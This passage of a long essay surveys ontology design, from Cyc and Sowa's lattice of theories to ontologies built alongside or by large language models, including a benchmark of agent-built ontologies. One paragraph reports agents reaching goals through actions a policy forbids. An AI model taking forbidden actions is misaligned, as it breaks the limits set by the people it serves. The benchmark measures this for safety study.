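Nirenburg's group came to worry more about that danger. In 1992 Hovy and Nirenburg were willing to accept some "syntactic pollution" from particular languages. By 1995 Nirenburg and colleagues called for a world model that was language-neutral and independently motivated. Mahesh wanted ontology developers to consider the physical differences between swimming and floating, and to leave sentences such as "The meat is swimming in gravy" to the lexicographers.

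### Many theories instead of one

Sowa (2006), in *A Dynamic Theory of Ontology*, doubts that anyone can write a single precise ontology of everything, because words change their meaning from one use to the next. In the simplest case, giving means handing something over, but people also give kicks and baths, and they can give away a large object by pointing at it. Buying a computer online can set off a series of international transactions, which the buyer can usually ignore. A definition of "buy" that included these transactions would be useless for most purposes, but someone needs the details when the computer doesn't arrive.

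Sowa therefore proposes a large collection of formal theories, each as big or small as its users need. The theories form a lattice, with each one above its more specialised versions and below its more general ones. Anyone can add a theory at any level without affecting programs that use the others.

A program can also search the lattice for a theory that fits its problem. It can drop axioms to reach a more general theory, add axioms to reach a more specific one, or replace some axioms with others. It can also reach a distant theory by analogy, renaming the terms. Sowa's example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Starting from Newton's theory of the earth's orbit around the sun, a reasoner would replace gravity with electrical attraction, rename the earth as an electron and the sun as a nucleus, then discard what no longer applies and add the quantum axioms. Lenat had hoped for a similar use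 of analogy.

Sowa sees Cyc's history as evidence for this approach. Its builders started with one consistent set of axioms and later divided it into thousands of microtheories. Sowa also reports that Lenat said Cyc's lowest, task-oriented levels were the most relevant to specific problems. Sowa finds that the most successful theories in science, engineering and business are small ones made for particular tasks.

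With a lattice of theories, the builders of a translation program and of a program that judges race walking could each have a theory of walking that left out what they didn't need, with both linked to a more general one, so nobody would have to choose one level of detail for everyone. But a program would still have to choose a theory each time it read a sentence, and a conversation can move suddenly from surgery to lawnmowers. Sowa proposes making that choice by reasoning about the theories themselves, but doesn't test this on a language system.

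### Whose needs?

McShane and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their ontology is more useful to their agents than the alternatives because "it responds to the needs of the agent systems that use it". But the same paper criticises developers who build an ontology for one application, along with those who work on a single component or a single small domain. McShane and colleagues don't think the solutions to such simplified problems add up, and compare the approach to expecting to learn how to build a skyscraper by combining the techniques for tents, log cabins and suburban houses.

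Their examples come from lists of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asking or apologising. One project, Verbmobil, used dozens of labels, including BYE and DIGRESS, neither of which is among the 12 labels of another project, the Map Task. A flight-booking system treated "Show Flight" as a speech act, combining the request with what the customer requested. Each list may have improved its own system, but a label like "Show Flight" can't be reused in a hospital system. These are sets of labels, not ontologies, but they show the interaction problem clearly, and McShane and colleagues object to them for much the same reason that Lenat objected to expert systems.

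The dispute involves three ranges of use. An ontology can serve one application, such as a flight-booking system, or one broad ability, such as understanding language, in every application that needs it. It can also serve any use at all, including those Cyc's builders call unforeseeable. McShane and colleagues build for a broad ability. The strongest objections to task-driven design, brittleness and the loss of reuse, apply mainly to ontologies built for a single application.

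Designing an ontology for a broad ability brings them fairly close to Cyc. Like Cycorp, they want people to record knowledge at the highest level of abstraction at which it holds, so that it applies in as many domains as possible. They also want their ontology to help agents learn more, which was one of Lenat's reasons for making Cyc large. Because people can talk about anything, an agent that understands ordinary conversation could need almost any piece of common sense.

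The remaining differences come partly from where each project began. Lenat's team planned to start from encyclopedia articles and what their readers must already know. Mahesh's team started from news articles and wanted enough knowledge to choose between the meanings of their words. For an article about a merger, Lenat's approach would call for the knowledge that one company can't buy another until both exist. Mahesh's approach would leave that out unless it was needed to choose a word's meaning.

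This gap narrows as agents acquire more abilities, because each new ability makes some of Cyc's apparently useless knowledge necessary. McShane and colleagues' agents are also meant to interpret what they see, and an agent watching people in a park would need to know the typical sizes of objects and the difference between walking and running, which Mikrokosmos left out.

The projects would still add that knowledge at different times. Cycorp's staff wrote the rule about removed parts before any client had a use for it, whereas a team following situated development would write it after a program had failed without it. Waiting takes less work but succeeds only if someone notices the failure. If a query for patients who had an appendectomy "in 2016 and 2017" finds nobody, a researcher will probably complain, and a developer can add the rule. A program that takes "range" to mean a stove when the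 cook used an oven still produces a sensible sentence, so people may never notice that a fact is missing.

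## What changes when the system is built on a large language model?

A large language model can usually tell that a cake goes in the oven without anyone entering that fact, and language models now resolve most everyday ambiguities of this kind without a hand-built ontology. Cycorp's staff used to look for such ambiguities in random pieces of text. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", where "its" refers to the horse but would refer to the barn if "roof" replaced "head". An ontologist would use that pair to record that barns have roofs and animals have heads, then add that an animal normally has only one head, that two horses never share one, and that a horse keeps the same head for life. A language model learns enough from ordinary text to interpret both sentences correctly.

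Hand-built resources also cover fewer words than large language models do. Nirenburg and colleagues ran nine sentences about changing a fuse on a ship through their language analyser. Its lexicon had no entry for "fuse", "holder", "bin", "rating", "amperage" or "retrieve", and no suitable sense of "stores" or "pull out". Claude 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, then proposed entries to fill the gaps.

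In 2023 Lenat and Marcus expected models to struggle with facts too obvious for anyone to write down. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Models have improved enormously since, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones. Bendiken (2024) argued in *KNOW* that language models largely remove the need to encode facts such as that the noon sky is blue or that people build houses for shelter.

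An explicit ontology therefore needs some other use. It could catch contradictions in what a model writes, show why a conclusion follows, give separately built programs the same definitions, or stop an agent from doing something forbidden.

### Joining a language model to Cyc

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI would need, including explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and keeping track of context. They concede that Cyc converses less well than a chatbot and is often too slow and not broad enough. Its advantage is that it can show its reasoning.

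Suppose a parent sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the parent is smiling. Cyc could answer with six pieces of common sense:

1. A daughter is one of her parents' children.
2. People love their children.
3. A first step is an important achievement.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. An achievement by someone you love makes you happy when you learn of it.
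6. Happy people smile.

Cyc starts by assuming that the parent is not smiling. Facts 1 and 2 imply that the parent loves the daughter. Facts 3 and 4 imply that the parent knows she has achieved something important, so by fact 5 the parent is happy, and by fact 6 the parent smiles, which contradicts the assumption. The result is a strong argument but not a proof, since each fact is true only by default. Anyone who asks why can see every step and the source of each fact.

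A language model would give the same answer and could write out similar reasons, but Nirenburg and colleagues object that a model's explanations are "post-hoc rationalizations". This objection matters little when the question is about a smiling parent, but it matters more when someone has to audit a medical decision.

Lenat and Marcus suggest five ways to combine the two kinds of system:

- Cyc could reject false statements that a model makes.
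- Cyc could generate millions or billions of obvious truths as training data for models.
- A model could translate English into CycL, which would help Cyc grow.
- Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation, and the model could put them into words.
- Cyc could look for explanations of patterns that statistical methods find.

Cycorp had already tried something like the last of these with the Cleveland Clinic. Correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases were very noisy, so Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early-onset osteoporosis and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the hospital's records.

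The translation idea had a less promising start. GPT-3, a model from 2020, translated into CycL a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain day. The result impressed Cycorp's staff at first, but it represented the date as what touched the object, used wrong predicate names and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus still thought that repairing such output might be easier for Cyc than translating English unaided. They also saw a way to train the model. Cyc can turn its own assertions into stilted English, so the model could translate them back into CycL and have its output checked against the originals.

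No published test appears to have combined a later model with the full Cyc or with SUMO. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) addresses Lenat and Marcus's list of desiderata but proposes a different reasoner, noting that Cyc is proprietary and complex. Speed might also be a problem. Around 2013 Cycorp switched off Cyc's general theorem prover after more than a million consecutive calls to it had timed out, so Cyc could check a chatbot's statement only if one of its specialised modules suited the question.

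### Ontologies that agents write for themselves

Current models write formal languages far better than GPT-3 did, so an agent can build an ontology for its current task. If such ontologies were good enough, it would hardly matter that designing for one task makes them harder to reuse. *AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are good enough, using nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT6-sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

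The 19,947 tasks come from 18 real sources in seven domains. In 7,033 tasks, the agent applies existing knowledge, for example by having a robot put a jar of honey in a cabinet. In 6,100, it repairs something defective, such as a cloud computing system that lacks the owner labels its policy requires. In 5,319, it matches up separate sources, such as a database of chemical reactions and a database of compounds. In the remaining 1,495, it builds something new that satisfies a source's constraints. A program native to each source, such as a policy engine or a simulator, checks the result.

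Shao and colleagues also replaced familiar identifiers with arbitrary ones and altered the sources, so that an answer memorised from training would be wrong.

They compared five ways of working:

- **Direct:** the model answers from the task description alone.
- **Retrieval:** the agent also gets relevant passages from the available evidence.
- **Native language:** the agent writes down what it learns in the source's own formal language, such as a language for security policies.
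- **Ontology:** the agent builds a small ontology and consults it while acting.
- **Retrieval and ontology:** the agent retrieves passages and organises what they contain into an ontology.

As a ceiling, they also gave agents the expert-written rules from which the answer key comes.

The ontologies were very small. In a sample of 200 runs, the median ontology had 3 concepts, 11 relations and properties, and about 1,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The largest had 14 concepts. In the 101 runs on matching tasks, the median ontology also had 36 mappings between sources, which made much of it a translation table.

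The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the nine models:

| Method | All tasks | Chemistry | Biology | Clinical | Workflow | Home | Policy | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 36.0 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 52.3 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 79.1 |
| Retrieval | 38.7 | 18.5 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 54.6 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 81.7 |
| Native language | 39.0 | 19.9 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 55.3 | 60.3 | 55.4 | 82.4 |
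| Ontology | 41.9 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 32.7 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 52.1 | 78.8 |
| Retrieval and ontology | 44.8 | 30.4 | 45.1 | 35.8 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 53.7 | 80.8 |
| Expert rules | 57.8 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 41.3 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 59.9 | 84.7 |

Adding an ontology to retrieval raised the success rate by 6.1 points. Chemistry pulls this average up because two of its task sets contain a quarter of all the tasks. When Shao and colleagues weighted the 16 task sets equally, the gain was 4.1 points and still statistically reliable. An ontology without retrieval beat retrieval alone by 3.2 points, but with equal weights the difference fell to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

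Agents with an empty ontology solved 21.0% of the tasks other than repairs, compared with 27.2% for direct answers and 33.7% for agents that filled in the ontology themselves. The benefit therefore came from the ontology's contents, not from the extra machinery.

### When the structure helped

The ontology helped most when agents had to connect sources that different people had compiled. On matching tasks, it raised the success rate from 24.1% with retrieval alone to 35.7%. On tasks that only applied existing knowledge, it added less than three percentage points, because the source usually stated the rule already. Retrieval found relevant passages about equally well in every domain, so the large gain in chemistry can't be due to better searching. Agents working in chemistry often need a link between two databases that no single passage contains.

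Adding an ontology to retrieval made results slightly worse in home, policy and web tasks. Policies and web interfaces already come with rules that a program can run, and agents did best on those tasks by writing in the same language as the rules.

The home tasks come closest to the common sense Cyc was meant to hold. Even the expert rules improved on retrieval by only 3 points there, compared with 41 in chemistry. This fits the idea that models have already learned most of what an ontology could add about jars and cabinets. The evidence is weak, though, because many of the robot's failures may come from poor planning, which more facts would not fix.

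Adding an ontology to retrieval improved all nine models' scores, by between 3.2 and 7.6 points. The gain depended less on a model's overall strength than on whether it could write usable mappings. Qwen 3.7 Flash had the lowest score on direct answers but gained 7.4 points, nearly as much as GPT6-sol. In an earlier test without an ontology, Qwen had returned a readable mapping for 95% of the eligible tasks, while GLM 5.3, which gained the least, had done so for only 29%.

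With the expert rules, agents solved 13 points more than with the best method they could manage alone. Agents could not be expected to close that gap entirely, because the rules and the answer key have the same origin. But in chemistry the expert rules nearly doubled the success rate, so the agents mostly lacked knowledge, not ways to use it. Agents also used fewer tokens per success with the expert rules (32,400) than with retrieval and an ontology (53,700), although this count leaves out the experts' own work.

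Shao and colleagues then deliberately damaged the expert rules. On 1,500 tasks that depended on the damaged element, the success rate fell from 79.1% to 55.5%, and repairing the element brought it back to 73.4%. On 900 tasks that didn't depend on it, the rate barely changed. Renaming or reordering the rules' elements without changing their meaning left the success rate at 78.9%. This is a rare case in which someone changed the form of a body of knowledge but not its content, and the change made almost no difference, though the study did not compare frames with separate assertions.

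The benchmark also includes two sets of policy tasks in which an agent can reach its goal through an action that the policy forbids. Counting such cases as failures lowered the success rate on those tasks by 4.0 points for agents with retrieval alone, about 2 points for agents that had written the constraints down, whether in an ontology or in the native policy language, and 0.6 points for agents with the expert rules. This is some evidence that explicit constraints make agents safer, and that they don't have to take the form of an ontology.

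No condition gave the agents a large general ontology, so the benchmark can't show whether Cyc or SUMO would have helped. Several of the benchmark's sources are big curated ontologies, including the Gene Ontology and ChEBI, a catalogue of chemical compounds. The agents' small ontologies often connected large ones that specialists had built over many years.

Each agent also built its ontology from scratch for every task. In *Automatic Ontology Construction Using LLMs as an External Layer of Memory*, Salovsky and Gorshkova (2026) propose keeping it instead. In their design, a language model extracts things and relations from texts and conversations, validates them, and adds them to a lasting ontology that it can check later work against. Mistakes would last too, and the damage experiment suggests how much harm one could do. People can also share the work with a model. In the case study in *Development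 of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2026), models suggested classes and relations for an ontology of user profiles, wrote its documentation and turned its competency questions into formal queries, which considerably reduced the manual effort.

### What programs still need to share

Bendiken's KNOW, an everyday ontology for applications such as personal assistants, leaves common sense to the language model. It covers places, events, people, groups and organisations. A concept qualifies if it is common to all human societies and useful in practice. KNOW leaves out the chain from person through primate and mammal to vertebrate. Cyc used much of that chain to prove that no person is a country. KNOW has separate relations for aunts, uncles, nephews and nieces, so that a program can look up these relationships instead of inferring them.

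KNOW is mainly a shared vocabulary. Bendiken generated code from it for 12 programming languages, so that programs from different companies can exchange a record of a person without converting it. KNOW checks little of the data. For example, it sets no limits on a person's age, because Bendiken wanted it to work for fictional characters, so an assistant that recorded a friend as 400 years old would get no warning. Bendiken reports no test of whether assistants work better with KNOW.

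Agents also need to know how far they can trust an outside source. Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, consider an agent choosing among knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. The publishers' descriptions list what each graph contains, but not what an agent can safely conclude from it. Payne and colleagues propose describing each graph in four respects:

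- how expressive its formal language is, and how well its data fit its own definitions
- how many of the concepts in the agent's task it defines
- what an agent may infer from an answer, including an empty one
- how much of this the agent can find out before sending a query

The second is the fraction of the concepts needed for the task that the graph's definitions cover. In their example, a conference organiser wants a list of researchers who have published recently but have never been invited speakers at a major conference. This task needs six concepts.

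The first graph defines only three of the six, so it scores 0.5. It contains the label "invited speaker" but doesn't specify what it means. The second graph defines all six but doesn't declare its list of invited speakers complete, so a researcher may be missing only because nobody recorded the invitation. The third defines all six and declares its list complete, so the agent can treat a missing name as evidence that the researcher wasn't invited. The second graph would be enough for a task that only asked for known invited speakers.

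A language model can interpret the phrase "invited speaker", but it can't determine from its general knowledge whether a particular list is complete. Somebody has to state whether it is, in a form that agents can rely on. Cyc's rule about mice and moose ran a similar risk because it relied on the absence of links.

To compute these profiles, agents need some agreement on what tasks there are. Payne and colleagues write that a universal ontology of tasks, like the universal upper ontologies that others attempted, would be "neither realistic nor necessary". Each application would instead list the concepts its tasks need, taking them from existing domain ontologies such as SNOMED CT for medicine, so the approach still depends on shared ontologies below the top level. The framework is still a proposal, and Payne and colleagues say that a way to measure whether it makes agents plan more reliably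 has yet to be developed.

### Large general ontologies since language models

Li and Wang (2025), in *Domain-Contextualized Concept Graphs*, make a broader case against fixed ontologies. They argue that Cyc, SUMO and BFO assume universal categories, but that the same concept belongs to different categories in different settings. They propose adding a domain to every statement and letting people define domains as needed. Apple can then be a fruit in plant taxonomy and a company in the technology industry without contradiction.

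This describes a problem fairly, but Cyc had dealt with much of it decades earlier. Every Cyc assertion belongs to a microtheory, and by 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named ones. Li and Wang's domains are easier to create, since each is a label such as "HighSchool@Math@Calculus", but someone still has to choose labels consistently. Li and Wang support their proposal with case studies in education, business and technical documentation rather than a comparison with Cyc or any other ontology.

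Designers still borrow from upper ontologies. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) built an ontology of what agents believe, want and intend. They started from 18 competency questions, such as which beliefs led to a given desire, and reused patterns from a lightweight version of DOLCE. Following DOLCE, they treat a belief as something that persists and forming a belief as a process. They then connected the ontology to language models and to a conventional reasoning platform. DOLCE saved them some decisions, much as Cyc's upper ontology had helped the SRI team. This suggests that upper ontologies can help people design new ones, but it doesn't show whether a model reasons better with an ontology.

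Chaudhri and colleagues make the strongest recent case for a new general resource. They think the lack of large stores of common-sense knowledge holds back practical applications, and that existing knowledge graphs have avoided the problem by recording mostly facts about particular things. The tests reported so far don't directly support this. In AutoOntologyBench, agents lacked specialised links between databases, which a store of common sense would not contain. But its designers didn't set out to test common sense, and a shortage that caused only occasional strange mistakes would be hard to see in average scores.

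### Putting the ontology in charge

In most systems that combine a language model with an ontology, the model produces the output and the ontology checks it. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025), for example, has a model produce text and a logical reasoner validate it. Nirenburg and colleagues instead want the ontology to determine what counts as valid knowledge, with the model as a tool for finding more of it.

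They had been moving this way for several years. In *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue*, Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane propose agents that keep learning throughout their lives by talking to neural models. *HARMONIC* (2024) describes robots with two layers of control. The upper layer uses the group's ontology to interpret language and images, make plans and explain them. The lower layer turns the plans into movements and handles reflexes. An explicit ontology is easier to justify in a robot than in a chatbot, because a person working beside a robot may need to know why it is about to act.

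The group had already experimented with using language models to expand its lexicon. In the later experiment with the ship's fuse, Claude 4.5 worked with the ontology, the lexicon and 1,780 checked text meaning representations. For the word "holder" in "Insert the fuse into the holder", the procedure went roughly like this:

1. The analyser found that INSERT needs a destination, which has to be a physical object or a place.
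2. Claude looked for a suitable concept. There was no HOLDER, but the lexicon linked "receptacle" to CONTAINER, "socket" to ELECTRICAL-SOCKET, and "bracket" and "clip" to FASTENER.
3. Claude chose CONTAINER and added that a holder is an instrument of HOLD.
4. The entry passed the checks, since CONTAINER exists, can have that property, and HOLD is an event.

The term "power panel" needed a new concept, ELECTRICAL-PANEL. Claude placed it under DEVICE because devices can have physical objects such as fuses as parts. The new concept then inherited everything already in the ontology about devices, for instance that they are typically made of metal.

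This could remove much of the labour that has kept the ontology small. However, in this experiment Claude carried out every step, including the checks that the design assigns to explicit rules. The group also describes the steps as a reconstruction made afterwards and doesn't claim that the model really worked this way, so the steps are open to the objection the group raises against other models' explanations. Nirenburg and colleagues plan to turn the steps into ordinary code, some of which already exists. A program that ran the checks separately would be a real safeguard.

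Even then, the checks would catch only contradictions. A fuse holder is arguably more like a socket than a container, but nothing in the ontology rules out CONTAINER, so an entry that classed it as one would pass. The process is still situated development, though with a faster developer. It starts only when the analyser meets a word, sense or construction it lacks, or a compound noun it can interpret only vaguely, so a missing fact about a familiar concept, like the missing link for OVEN, would still go unnoticed.
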